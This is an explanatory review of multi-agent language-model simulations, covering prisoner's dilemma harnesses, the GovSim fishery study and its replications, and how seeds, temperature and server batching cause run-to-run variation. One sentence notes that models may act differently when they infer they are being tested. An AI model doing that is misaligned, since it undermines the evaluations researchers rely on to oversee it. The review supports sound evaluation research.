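# Multi-agent simulations as evidence about AI agents: open platforms, single-model studies and statistical tests

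## Agent simulators and the claims drawn from them

A multi-agent simulation is a computer experiment in which several AI agents act in a shared environment, such as a town, a market, a social network or a two-player game, under rules that a researcher sets. Since 2023 many researchers have built the agents from large language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text to continue whatever text they receive. They use the results to draw conclusions about how AI agents, or people, behave together. A single recorded run is enough for some of these conclusions, but others need dozens of runs, several models, or evidence from outside the simulator.

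A language model on its own only turns text into text. An agent is a model plus the software around it, which *EASE Configuration Facilitates A Reproducible Science of LLM Social Simulations* (Sarangi, Puelma Touzel and colleagues, 2026) calls a harness. The harness consists of standing instructions, a persona (a description of the role to play), a store of memories, and sometimes a procedure for reasoning before acting. Changing the model or the harness makes a different agent. Agents interact in a simulation platform, or testbed. The platform selects what each agent sees of the environment, converts the agent's reply into an event in that environment, and sets the timing, such as whether agents move in turn or all at once.

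A run is one execution of a simulation from start to finish. A condition is one setting of everything the researcher controls. Results can differ between runs of the same condition, partly because of random seeds and the model's sampling temperature, so researchers may run a condition many times.

### One round of a game

The repeated prisoner's dilemma is a common small example. Two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) ran a ten-round version in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*. In each round, both players get 3 points if they both cooperate and 1 point if they both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 points and the other gets none. A player always scores more in a single round by defecting, whatever the other does, but two defectors each score less than two cooperators. Because the game repeats, each player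 can respond to the other's last move.

Suppose two rounds are over. Both agents cooperated in round 1, and agent B defected in round 2. The state of the environment is now a record of moves and points, and the platform writes it out from each agent's side. Agent A's copy looks like this:

| Round | You | Other agent | Your payoff | Other agent's payoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Cooperate | Cooperate | 3 | 3 |
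| 2 | Cooperate | Defect | 0 | 5 |

The harness then builds the prompt, the full text sent to the model, from the persona (in one condition, "a strategic participant focused on maximizing your long-term payoff"), the rules, the table and a request for a move. The platform searches the model's reply for a valid action. If it finds none, it queries the model once more, and if the second reply contains no valid action either, it records a defection. Once both agents have moved, the platform looks up the payoffs and adds a third row to the table. The model retains nothing between calls, so the table is the agent's only memory of the game, and information left out of the prompt cannot affect the next move. After ten rounds, the researcher computes the cooperation rate, the fraction of rounds in which an agent cooperated.

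Even in a game this small, the researcher's choices could affect the results. The rule for unreadable replies makes a garbled answer look the same as a betrayal in the data. Other teams set the game up differently. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) renames the actions Blue and Yellow and requires a reply of exactly one character. In *The Memory Curse* (2026), the model may reason for up to 500 words before it answers, and the prompt states a 99% chance that another round will follow. All of these are repeated prisoner's dilemmas between language models, but they probably would not all give the same cooperation rate.

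### Stand-ins for people, or AI agents as the subject

Researchers use this game to ask two questions. In a proxy study, the agents stand in for people. For example, *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* tests whether open models reproduce human patterns of cooperation over 100 rounds. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026), also a proxy study, places its agents on the same social networks that an earlier experiment used with human players.

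In a direct study, the AI agents are the subject and only their surroundings are simulated. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) has agents built on three commercial models play a ten-round game to test whether their behaviour changes when every payoff is scaled by the same factor. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a market in which some agents shop on behalf of customers and others sell on behalf of businesses. The aim is to learn what AI shoppers do, so they don't need to resemble human shoppers. The same data can be used to study both people and AI agents. Ye and colleagues write about simulating human groups, but they measured the behaviour of four AI models, and those measurements are valid whether or not any human would play that way.

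Many doubts about simulations concern ways that language models differ from people. These differences are errors in a proxy study but findings in a direct study. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*, point out that language models write longer, more polite text than people and often turn a persona into a stereotype. *AI Behavioral Science* (2025), a research agenda from a group of social and computer scientists, adds that simulated samples tend to vary less than human ones.

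The other doubts remain. The restaurants and building contractors in the market that Bansal and colleagues built are invented. Behaviour changes with the wording and order of a prompt. A result about one model may not hold for others, and the provider can alter or withdraw that model without notice. *AI Behavioral Science* therefore describes findings on commercial models as "dated observations of a moving target". Models may also act differently when they infer that someone is testing them, and their training data may include the literature on the games they play.

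Direct studies also have a weakness. Their agents are real AI agents, but a model with a two-sentence persona and a ten-row table for memory is not much like the agents people use. The closer a study's harness is to one in actual use, the more meaningful it is to call its agents real.

Research on agent simulators inherited its worry about human likeness from agent-based modelling, which Larooij and Törnberg trace to Thomas Schelling's 1971 models of segregation, in which simulated residents followed a few fixed rules. Agent-based modelling grew through the 1990s as computers became cheap, then stalled after 2010, when critics objected that the rules reflected the modeller's hunches more than data. Language models revived it. In 2023 a team led by Joon Sung Park published "generative agents", a simulated small town whose 25 inhabitants kept running memories in plain English, made plans and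 organised a party. Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues note in *Integrating LLM in Agent-Based Social Simulation* (2025) that the evaluation concentrated on whether the behaviour was believable and coherent. Larger and more general software followed: Concordia, a library of reusable parts for building such worlds; AgentSociety, with more than 10,000 agents; and OASIS, designed for up to a million. Magentic Marketplace belongs to the same line of work, but its designers had AI agents in mind from the start.

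### Why simulate, and why doubt the results

In *The need for multi-agent experiments*, a post on the Alignment Forum (a discussion site for AI safety research), Soto (2024) argues for studying groups of AI agents directly. AI's effect on society depends on which agents people deploy, where they deploy them, and how those agents interact with one another and with everything else. Safety research has mostly studied agents individually, but a group of good agents is not necessarily a good group, and theory simple enough to solve on paper may miss effects that appear only at scale. Releasing a whole economy of agents to see what happens would be irresponsible, so Soto proposes large experiments, somewhat like military wargames, on the AI systems that people actually worry about.

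In the market study, every model that Bansal and colleagues tested had a strong bias towards the first offer it received, which made a fast response worth 10 to 30 times as much to a seller as a better product. Because the Mexican restaurants in the simulation were imaginary, the study could expose this bias without the financial losses it might cause in real commerce.

The largest difficulty Soto acknowledges is that results from short, simple experiments may not hold over long periods in a complicated world. Realism also conflicts with safety, since giving agents internet access makes a test more lifelike but more dangerous. Soto makes a good case for running the experiments, but that case gives no particular reason to believe any one result.

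Larooij and Törnberg reviewed 35 papers that used interacting language-model agents to simulate human social behaviour, and found reasons to doubt such simulations. In 15 of the papers the only validation was subjective, typically someone's judgement that the behaviour looked plausible, and in some studies the judge was another language model. Most of the 35 relied on a single run. The reviewers argue that language models may make the old problem of validating simulations worse. A reader could inspect the rules of a Schelling model, whereas a language model is opaque, gives different outputs to the same input, and may repeat published findings from its training text.

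Cost discourages the obvious remedy. Larooij and Törnberg price a modest simulation of 100 agents at $5 a run on OpenAI's cheapest model of June 2025, and at $100 a run on a stronger one. To try ten values of each of two settings, with ten repetitions, takes 1,000 runs, which comes to $5,000 or $100,000. (They give the second figure as half a million, apparently a slip in the multiplication.)

*Too Human to Model* (2025) goes further, arguing that language-model agents are too detailed to serve as an abstract model of society and too artificial to explain a real one. Taillandier and colleagues would use them mainly for interactive applications such as serious games, and consider them problematic for explanation and prediction.

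These criticisms apply only partly to direct studies of AI agents. The review included only papers that set out to simulate people, so its count of subjective checks is not evidence about research on AI agents as such. The reliance on single runs is a problem in direct studies too, because a single run is no more informative when the agents don't represent people, and runs cost just as much. Opacity matters less, because in a direct study the black box is the object under examination and not a questionable part of the model.

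In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions*, Cecilia Elena Tilli criticises direct studies specifically, arguing that another round of prisoner's dilemma is weak evidence about advanced agents in the real world. Tilli objects that the games are too simple, that agents respond to framing unrelated to the incentives, and that they may recognise a test. Tilli adds that agents have been poor strategists, so apparent cooperation may be incompetence. This last objection rests on work from 2024 and is probably the most outdated, as Tilli expected. Tilli proposes measuring separate properties of agents, such as whether they keep commitments even when doing so leaves them worse off, and then running simulations to check the predictions that follow. This is arguably a better use of simulations.

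### Five kinds of claim

Much of this disagreement is about which conclusion a simulation is supposed to support. Ye and colleagues suggest that stronger claims need more checks. In their scheme, exploratory findings need tests of the prompt, the seed and the model, claims about mechanisms need plausible alternative set-ups, and policy advice needs wider coverage and more precision. Dividing claims into five kinds instead of three makes it easier to see what a given study is missing.

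An existence claim says that a behaviour can occur under stated conditions. For example, two agents built on OpenAI's GPT-5.2 can cooperate even though their persona instructs them to look for patterns to exploit. One run is enough to support such a claim, provided the researcher has read the log and ruled out an artefact. A lone defection in Ye and colleagues' game would need that check, since it might be an unreadable reply. Existence claims are useful because even a single run in which sellers' agents fixed prices would be reason enough to watch for price fixing. It is far harder to show that a behaviour cannot occur. A behaviour that occurs in one run out of ten has about a 4% chance of not appearing in any of 30 runs.

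In a frequency claim, the researcher gives a number for how often a behavior occurs. For example, pairs of GPT-5.2 agents cooperated 98.2% of the time, averaged over 30 runs, when the persona was written in plain prose. When Ye and colleagues rewrote the persona as a bulleted list, the rate was 23.0%. A frequency claim therefore applies only to the condition tested. It also requires repeated runs, a margin of error and a decision about what counts as one observation.

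The claim that the rewriting caused the drop of 75.2 percentage points requires two conditions that differ in only one respect, and a gap too large to be explained by ordinary variation between runs. The gap is large enough, with a 95% confidence interval from 62.0 to 88.3 points. But the texts differ in more than the use of bullets, because the list also drops the opening words "You are" and gives staying "strategic and competitive" its own line. The experiment therefore shows that replacing one text with the other changes cooperation, which is already remarkable, but it cannot establish that the bullets caused the change.

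Generality claims extend a result to models or settings that nobody tested. Ye and colleagues compared the effect of the rewritten persona in two situations, against simple programmed opponents and between two language-model agents. For GPT-5.2, the effect averaged 27.1 points against the programs and was 75.2 points between agents. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash also showed a larger effect between agents. A researcher who had tested only these three models might well have concluded that interaction amplifies language models' sensitivity to their prompts. With the fourth model, DeepSeek-V3.2, interaction reduced the effect by 8.8 points. A generality claim needs a representative sample of the models and settings it covers, and three models that agree may not be representative.

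A deployment claim is a claim that a result holds for agents doing real work outside the simulator, for example that AI shopping agents will favour the fastest seller when real customers use them. Repeated runs and extra models give only limited support for such a claim. The researcher also has to show that the real market resembles the simulated one in whatever produces the bias, which might be the way offers arrive or the lack of an instruction to wait and compare. Records of what deployed shopping agents bought would be better evidence than any number of further runs.

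## What open-source platforms make possible, and what repeat studies found

Most claims about agents need more runs than the original team made, and some need runs by people with no stake in the result. Public code makes both easier. It also lets a second team change one part of a simulation without changing the rest, but only if the software keeps its parts separate, and many simulators don't. Sarangi and colleagues describe existing simulators as monolithic, with parts so entangled that it is very hard to tell whether a result comes from the prompts, the training data or the rules of interaction.

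Their alternative is EASE, a scheme named after the four parts into which it divides a simulation: environment, agents, simulation engine and evaluation. The repeated prisoner's dilemma divides like this:

| Part | What belongs to it | In the prisoner's dilemma |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Environment | The state of the world, what each agent sees of it, and how a reply becomes an event | The record of moves, each agent's copy of the table, the rule that counts an unreadable reply as a defection |
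| Agents | Model, standing instructions, persona, memory, reasoning procedure | GPT-5.2 with a two-sentence persona |
| Simulation engine | Who acts when, and how much each agent may do per turn | Simultaneous moves, one per round |
| Evaluation | The scenario, any questions put to agents during the run, and calculations on the logs | The cooperation rate |

Sarangi and colleagues also wrote SiliSocS (Silicon Society Sandbox), an open-source platform that lets researchers set each part of a simulation in a configuration file. Every run saves the final configuration, the random seeds, the scenario, a log of events and actions, and the computed results. A study file links each run to the hypothesis it tests.

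One of their case studies tested whether agents on a simulated social network do more when an algorithm picks the posts they see than when posts appear in chronological order. At first each agent could take at most 12 actions per episode, and the type of timeline made no difference because nearly every agent was close to the cap. When they raised the cap to 20, agents averaged 16.91 actions with one recommendation algorithm and 15.60 with the chronological timeline. Sixteen actions on ten visible posts is unrealistic, so they added prompts that encouraged restraint. The strictest prompt cut activity to about two actions, and the difference between timelines shrank or disappeared. A team that reused someone else's code with the cap of 12 would probably have reported that algorithms have no effect.

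Another case study examined what makes agents' writing style vary. Sampling temperature made almost no difference. GPT-4o wrote more varied posts than the smaller GPT-4o mini, but rewording the instruction for choosing an action had an even larger effect on how much the agents differed from one another. Richer personas widened the range of opinions but barely changed the variety of wording, so whether personas increase diversity depends on which of the two is measured.

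Part of this design comes from Google DeepMind's Concordia library, which supplies ready-made agents and a "game master", a component that gives each agent its observations and determines the results of the actions it attempts. Concordia has no fixed way to organise simulations into controlled experiments, and using it takes a lot of code. Even standard examples with two to four agents take at least 1,100 lines of Python, according to the United Nations University (UNU), which hosts a web tool called the Concordia Simulation Builder. The Builder replaces the code with a form. It can run a simulation many times, vary the sampling temperature and the number of steps between runs (a parameter sweep), and export the results as a single table. The sweeps cover only those two settings, so they would have missed the effect of the rewritten persona in Ye and colleagues' game.

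### GovSim, a shared fishery

GovSim (Governance of the Commons Simulation) is a good test of what open code makes possible because three other teams have repeated it. Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) built it in *Cooperate or Collapse* to find out whether language-model agents can share a resource without exhausting it.

Five agents fish in one lake, which holds up to 100 tons. Each month they decide privately how much to catch, and the platform carries out all five catches at once. If they ask for more than the lake holds, the platform hands out the fish at random, ton by ton. It then announces who caught what, and the agents discuss the month in a group chat. The remaining fish double at the end of the month, up to 100 tons. If the stock falls below 5 tons, it collapses for good. A run lasts at most 12 months.

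If the lake holds *h* tons and the group catches *x*, the next month begins with 2(*h* − *x*) tons, up to a maximum of 100. The stock holds steady or grows as long as the group takes no more than *h*/2. When the lake is full, that limit is 50 tons, or 10 for each of the five agents. If each agent takes 10 tons a month, each finishes the year with 120 tons. If each takes 20 in the first month, the lake is emptied and each finishes with 20. Each agent's goal, set in the prompt, is to maximise its own long-run income, so restraint is in every agent's interest if the others hold back too.

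Piatti and colleagues tested 16 models in a fishery simulation, with five runs per model and the same model behind all five agents. GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o sustained the fish stock for 12 months in every run. Claude 3 Opus did so in three runs, Qwen-110B in two and GPT-4 in one. The other 11 models never did, and most of them emptied the lake in the first month. Piatti and colleagues concluded that only the largest and most powerful models ever reach a sustainable outcome.

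Their headline figure, a best survival rate "below 54%", is easy to misread because it pools the fishery with two scenarios that have the same arithmetic but different stories, about sheep on a pasture and factories on a river. GPT-4o sustained the resource in all five fishery runs, but in only one of five pasture runs and two of five river runs, for a total of 8 out of 15, or 53%.

Their second claim concerned "universalization", which means asking what would happen if everybody did the same. They added a sentence to each agent's memory saying that if everyone fishes more than F tons, the stock will shrink next month, where F is a number the platform computes from the current stock. Average survival rose by four months. Llama-3-70B, which had failed in every fishery run, succeeded in all five. But the added sentence contains both a moral idea and the answer to the arithmetic problem, and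 this experiment can't separate their effects.

### Three ways to repeat a simulation

People use "reproduce" for three different checks. One is repeating the computation, which means running the original analysis on the original logs to see whether it gives the same numbers, and this catches mistakes. Readers can do a little of this checking with only the published tables. In a GovSim experiment that adds a greedy newcomer to a group of GPT-4o agents, the baseline row for the fishery contains GPT-4-turbo's figures. The newcomer therefore seems to lower the average catch from 108.8 tons to 81.0, although GPT-4o's own baseline was 71.4. This is probably a copying error, unless that part of the experiment ran on GPT-4-turbo.

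Repeating the experiment means making new runs under the same conditions to see whether the conclusion holds. The numbers will differ somewhat even if it does. If the second team changes the model too, it is also testing whether the conclusion applies to other models.

Rebuilding a simulation on another platform can reveal that a result depends on an unreported detail of the original software. In their third case study, Sarangi and colleagues rebuilt a simulation of echo chambers by Wang and colleagues. On networks where a few agents have most of the connections, polarisation rose by 0.590, compared with 0.584 in the original, and the correlation between neighbours' opinions rose by 0.579, compared with 0.670. Some of the numbers were further apart on two other kinds of network, so Sarangi and colleagues call the match qualitative. The pattern also held in a Twitter-like environment, but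 not with a different model. When Qwen3.5-4B replaced GPT-4o mini, agents still changed their beliefs, but neighbours' opinions no longer correlated positively.

### What the repeat studies of GovSim found

Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, repeated the fishery experiment with eight of the original models. They had about 70 hours of computing time, so they made three runs per condition instead of five. These are the numbers of runs in which the stock lasted 12 months:

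| Model | Standard prompt, Piatti and colleagues | Standard prompt, Curvo and colleagues | With universalization, Piatti and colleagues | With universalization, Curvo and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4-turbo | 5 of 5 | 3 of 3 | not reported | 3 of 3 |
| GPT-4o | 5 of 5 | 3 of 3 | 5 of 5 | 3 of 3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 5 | 3 of 3 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0 of 5 | 0 of 3 | 5 of 5 | 3 of 3 |
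| Llama-3-8B | 0 of 5 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 5 | 3 of 3 |
| Mistral-7B | 0 of 5 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 3 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0 of 5 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 3 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0 of 5 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 3 |

With the standard prompt, every model passed or failed as before. Universalization helped again, and Curvo and colleagues consider both claims confirmed. The two teams' counts for Llama-3-8B look different, but three runs are too few to conclude much. A model that sustains the stock only half the time would still pass all three runs one time in eight.

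Other measures agreed less well. Over-usage, the share of catches above the sustainable limit, was 21% for Llama-3-8B in the original and 87% in the repeat. The teams may have computed it differently. The repeat confirms which models exhaust the lake, but I would not rely on either study's finer numbers without checking the code.

Curvo and colleagues then tried newer models. DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, did as well as GPT-4-turbo. GPT-4o mini emptied the lake in the first month, but it caught the ideal 120 tons per agent when its prompt included the universalization sentence. They also tested a reversed scenario, which they describe as mathematically the same, where five housemates had to remove accumulating trash. Most of the models that had failed in the fishery succeeded in this version, including GPT-4o mini and Llama-3-8B. This is evidence against the idea that small models can't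 sustain a shared resource.

In the second repeat, van Erven, Zafeirakis and colleagues (2025), in *[Re] Cooperate or Collapse*, also reproduced the effect of model size. They added Phi-4, DeepSeek-R1 and a distilled version of R1 (a smaller model trained on the larger one's output), and found that models trained to reason did better than general-purpose models of similar size. Silverio et al. (2026), in *Reproducibility Study*, found a clear counterexample to the size claim. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a distilled model with 14 billion parameters, sustained the stock, whereas Llama-3-70B, five times as large, had failed in both earlier fishery experiments. The claim that only the largest models can sustain the stock was fair for the models available in early 2024, but it does not hold for language models in general.

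Silverio et al. confirmed that adding the universalization sentence helps, but traced most of the gain to the number in it. Prompts with explicit numerical guidance consistently did better than abstract ethical ones. Van Erven and colleagues similarly found that older models benefit a lot from explicit limits, while newer ones cope better when the limits are only implied. The original explanation, that agents do better when they reason about everyone acting alike, is therefore mostly wrong.

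A repeat study can also add a comparison that the original lacked. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness"* (Garcia et al., 2025) revisited a benchmark in which several agents negotiate, and found that in many scenarios a single agent did about as well as the group.

### What open code does not secure

Released code may not run. Curvo and colleagues found that GovSim relied on outdated software packages and that its setup files didn't work. The original team fixed the files after being contacted. Curvo and colleagues also found a bug in the original team's later code for mixing different models in one group. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance* (2025) found more serious problems among 18 software-engineering studies that used OpenAI models and had released their materials. Only five were fit to run, and none of those could be fully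 reproduced.

Repeating a study requires the original model as well as working code. GovSim used seven hosted models, which run on the provider's computers and can't be downloaded. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* page lists retirement dates of July 2025 for Claude 3 Sonnet, January 2026 for Opus and April 2026 for Haiku. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page lists 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for the versions of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4-turbo, and *Deprecation notice*, a company email reposted on OpenAI's developer forum, gives the same date for the GPT-4o version. The open models are still available, but all of them except Qwen-110B failed. Another team can still check that Llama-3-8B empties the lake, but can no longer check through the companies' ordinary interfaces that GPT-4-turbo doesn't.

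Newer studies will become outdated just as quickly. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, published in August 2026, runs GovSim on four models, with five runs per condition. OpenAI will shut down two of the models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, on 14 January 2027.

Anthropic has made partial exceptions. It still offers Claude 3 Opus to paying users of its chat website and has committed to preserving the weights of retired models. It acknowledges that researchers lose access to models for comparative studies when those models are retired.

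Substituting a newer model changes the experiment, possibly a lot. *The Silicon Society Cookbook* (Bück-Kaeffer, Sarangi and colleagues, 2026) varied seven design choices across 595 runs of a simulated social network and found that the choice of model affected the outcome most. A newer model may also not accept the original settings. GovSim fixes the sampling temperature at zero, but Anthropic's current interface rejects any request that sets a temperature. This also rules out half of the Concordia Builder's sweeps on new Claude models.

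Worse, a substitution can go unnoticed. Make, a company that sells automation software, warned in its notice *OpenAI model deprecations on March 26, 2026* that workflows built on several old GPT-4 versions might still display the old name while sending requests to GPT-4.1. A researcher who copied the displayed name would report the wrong model.

Shared code also spreads mistakes. All three repeat teams worked within the GovSim framework, so a flaw in its rules could have affected all of them. One suspect default is that agents make their first catch before they can talk, which Curvo and colleagues consider the main cause of the early collapses. If the discussion came first, some of the weaker models might well survive, which would narrow the gap between large and small models. Repeating the study with the same default can't test this. Bück-Kaeffer and colleagues wrote their own simulator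 to avoid being bound by the assumptions of existing ones. Writing every assumption into a configuration file doesn't make the assumptions sound either, as Sarangi and colleagues point out, since a carefully documented prompt can still give away the desired result.

### What a release needs to contain

For another team to carry out all three kinds of repetition, a release needs:

- the code, with the exact version of every package it depends on, and a short test run with its expected output;
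- the complete configuration of every condition, including settings left at their defaults;
- every prompt as the model received it, and the rules for reading replies and handling invalid ones;
- the dated identifier of each model, the provider, the dates of the runs and, for open models, the exact file, since compressed versions may behave differently;
- the seeds, the sampling settings and the number of runs per condition, including runs that crashed or that the team left out;
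- the full log of each run, with every prompt, reply and change in the environment;
- the analysis code and the results of each run, as well as the averages;
- a description of the rules in plain language, detailed enough for someone to rebuild the simulation without looking at the code.

GovSim's release covers much of this, including the prompts and exact model identifiers. For studies of hosted models, the logs are the hardest item to replace because nobody can generate them again once the provider retires the model.

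## Random seeds, sampling temperature and other causes of variation between runs

Two runs with the same code, prompts and model can end differently. Language models generate text partly at random, the platform may shuffle the turn order or assign names at random, and the computers that run the model add small errors. How much evidence a second run adds depends on which of these causes differed between the two runs.

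### How a model chooses the next word

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. It gives every possible next token *i* a score *z_i*, and the software converts the scores into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

*T* is the sampling temperature, and the sum runs over all possible tokens. The software then draws one token at random with these probabilities.

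Suppose an agent in the repeated prisoner's dilemma is choosing the first token of its reply from only three possible tokens. At temperature T = 1.0, the exponentials of their scores are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11. "Cooperate" has the highest score, so its probability is 7.39 / 11.11, or 66.5%.

| Next token | Score | T = 0.3 | T = 0.7 | T = 1.0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cooperate | 2 | 96.4% | 77.1% | 66.5% |
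| Defect | 1 | 3.4% | 18.5% | 24.5% |
| Perhaps | 0 | 0.1% | 4.4% | 9.0% |

Small differences per word add up over a run. If the scores stayed the same for ten rounds, the agent would open with "Cooperate" every round in 70% of runs at a temperature of 0.3, but in only 7% at 0.7 and 2% at 1.0.

Token probabilities depend only on the ratio of score to temperature, so two models can differ in randomness at the same temperature. If one model's scores are twice as far apart as another's, it behaves at temperature 1.0 as the other does at 0.5. At T = 0 the formula would divide by zero, so the software takes the token with the highest score, a method called greedy decoding.

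### How one word changes the rest of a run

If the agent draws "Defect" in round 2, the defection goes into the table that both agents read in every later round. The other agent may retaliate, which also goes into the table. By round 10, two runs that differed in a single draw may have little in common. *Low-Margin Branch Points in Deterministic LLM Deliberation* (2026) describes the same process in committees of language models, where every token an agent writes becomes part of what the others read. Not every such difference changes the committee's final decision.

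*Chaos in reason* (2026) examines how a tiny change to a single model's internal numbers affects its written reasoning. At first, the changed and unchanged versions chose the same tokens, and the difference between their internal numbers sometimes shrank. Once one token differed, the two texts diverged quickly.

Small changes in wording can produce large differences between runs, even without randomness. In *Collective AI can amplify tiny perturbations into divergent decisions*, Shimao, Khern-am-nuai and Kim (2026) had committees of five agents discuss policy scenarios for 20 rounds. When the researchers used their own hardware and fixed every source of randomness, exact reruns were identical, but discussions of slightly reworded versions of the same scenario still drifted apart and often ended in a different recommendation.

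Shimao and colleagues also repeated identical runs on hosted models at temperature zero and measured how much the committees' average preferences differed between runs in each round. In one scenario, the difference grew by about 2% a round when all five agents used the same model and had no assigned roles. It grew by about 10% a round when the agents used different models, enough to multiply a difference by five between rounds 3 and 20. Cutting the number of earlier arguments the agents remembered from 15 to 3 slowed the growth in all four scenarios where they tried it, which suggests that differences spread partly because agents reread earlier arguments. Ye and colleagues found that interaction between agents could damp small changes as well as amplify them.

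### What a seed controls

A random number generator is a formula that produces a fixed sequence of numbers from a starting number, called the seed. A simulation of language-model agents needs random numbers in at least two places.

The environment seed fixes whatever the platform randomizes, such as which agents meet, which moves first and where each one starts. In *PAVE* (2026), a simulated society, this seed sets small variations in the timing and position of scripted characters, and the order in which agents act. The sampling seed fixes the random draws from the model's probabilities. If the random number generator returns 0.80 on a scale from 0 to 1, the agent in the table above writes "Defect" at T = 1.0, because "Cooperate" covers only draws up to 0.665. The same draw gives "Cooperate" at T = 0.3.

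Varying only the world seed or only the agents' seed measures less of the variation between runs than varying both. *MC-EvoBench* (2026), which tests agents in Minecraft, uses one world and five different seeds for the agents. The spread of its results shows how much the agents' performance varies in that world, but they might perform better or worse in another.

With a hosted model, the researcher fully controls only the environment seed, because sampling happens on the provider's computers. If the provider accepts a sampling seed, that seed fixes the random draws but not the model's scores for possible next tokens, which can vary slightly between runs. *ERRAND* (2026), a study of how agents maintain their memories, states that a rerun with the same seed recreates the simulated world and the general distribution of results, but not the numbers of any particular run.

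Setting the temperature to zero removes the randomness from token sampling, but the environment seed can still make runs differ. *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026) found that conversations between agents still varied from run to run at temperature zero. Each run started by giving the agents new names and identifiers, which then became part of the conversation.

### Why temperature zero does not guarantee identical output

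A hosted model at temperature zero may give different answers to the same request, even when every name and prompt is held fixed. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of an addition can change its result. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a technical post from the AI company Thinking Machines, gives an extreme example. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it returns 0, because the 0.1 is lost to rounding. If it first subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ and then adds 0.1, it returns 0.1.

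A model's scores come from a very large number of such additions. To save time, a server processes requests from many users together in a batch. The size of the batch depends on how many other people are using the server, and it affects the order in which the server adds the numbers for each request. The resulting change in the scores usually has no effect, but if the two highest-scoring tokens are almost tied, it can reverse their order and change the rest of the run.

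The same request to a language model can give different results because the server batches it with other users' requests, which vary unpredictably. Engineers often attribute the variation to parallel processors finishing in an unpredictable order, but Thinking Machines shows that this is mostly wrong for language models, since the same batch processed twice gives the same result.

The company sent 1,000 identical requests to Qwen3-235B at temperature zero and received 80 different completions, which first diverged at about the 103rd token, according to tianpan.co's *Temperature Zero Is Not Determinism* (2026). After its engineers rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected the output, all 1,000 completions were identical. The rewritten version was slower, taking 42 seconds for a task that had taken 26, according to a thread on OpenAI's developer forum also titled *Defeating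 Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that changing the number or version of the graphics processors can also alter a model's answers under greedy decoding. A researcher who wants exact repetition therefore has to keep the same machine as well as the same seed.

### When extra runs are only copies

If a researcher achieves exact repetition, 100 runs of a simulation produce 100 identical logs, which contain no more information than one. A standard formula would give a margin of error of zero, which is correct for what this exact set-up does but badly misleading about how the agents usually behave. In *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking* (2026), two-agent games were almost deterministic over 100 simulations at temperature zero, and the paper acknowledges that conventional statistical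 inference doesn't apply there.

A slightly higher temperature may not help much. With the scores in the table above, an agent at T = 0.1 would write "Defect" about once in 22,000 draws. Nearly all the variation at that temperature comes from points where two tokens have almost the same score, so repeating a run that has no such points adds almost no information.

Because GovSim used a temperature of zero, GPT-4o's five runs in the fishery may have closely resembled one another. If they did, its five successes are weaker evidence than five independent ones. The runs were probably not all identical, since Claude 3 Opus succeeded in three of its five runs under the same settings, but only the logs can show how similar they were.

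In *AgentCity*, Ruan and Zhang (2026) describe an experiment in which up to 1,000 agents share resources and write their own rules, but they have not yet reported results. They chose a temperature of 0.1 because they feared that ten runs at zero might be nearly identical. To check for near-copies, they will count the distinct outcomes across the ten runs of each scenario before calculating any statistics. If the median count is below three, they will repeat the runs with the same seeds at 0.3 and base their main conclusions on the new results.

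Every experiment would fail the check as written, because it records each outcome only as a success or a failure, so the count can never exceed two. The paper's main text gives a different rule, which adds seeds if the effective number of runs falls below 80% of the actual number. Ten runs would then need a count of at least eight, which is also impossible.

The idea is still good, but a better version would compare complete logs to find where each pair of runs first differs and whether the agents' later decisions differ too. Changing the temperature to 0.3 is also questionable, because it changes the agents under study. Ruan and Zhang already draw their agents' abilities and costs at random, so making new draws for each run would produce real variety without changing the temperature.

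### How much repeated evaluations vary

The most thorough measurement of this variation covers coding agents working alone. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) tested three open models on SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of 500 real software bugs. Each model ran with two harnesses and at two temperatures, zero and the setting its developer recommends. The study ran each of the 12 combinations ten times, for 60,000 attempts in total.

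The best and worst of the ten runs were between 2.2 and 6.0 percentage points apart, depending on the combination. A developer who runs each agent once could therefore report an improvement of two or three points that is only luck. Results still varied at temperature zero, even for the two models that ran on the team's own servers. For Qwen3-32B with one harness, the standard deviation rose from 0.7 to 1.2 points, though with ten runs at each setting that increase could easily be chance.

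Runs diverged later at temperature zero. With the same harness, the median first difference between two DeepSWE-preview runs came at token 5 at the recommended temperature and at token 56 at temperature zero. Two Qwen3-32B runs at temperature zero had the same first 93 tokens, then one continued "Let me search" and the other "Let me check". The first run looked in a single file and put its fix in the wrong place, while the second searched the whole directory and solved the problem.

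The effect of temperature on success depended on the model. DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of the problems at a temperature of 1.0 and 20.4% at zero. Devstral-2 solved 63.5% at 0.2 and 63.8% at zero, a difference well within the noise. The two comparisons cover different temperature ranges, so Devstral-2's success rate might also change at 1.0.

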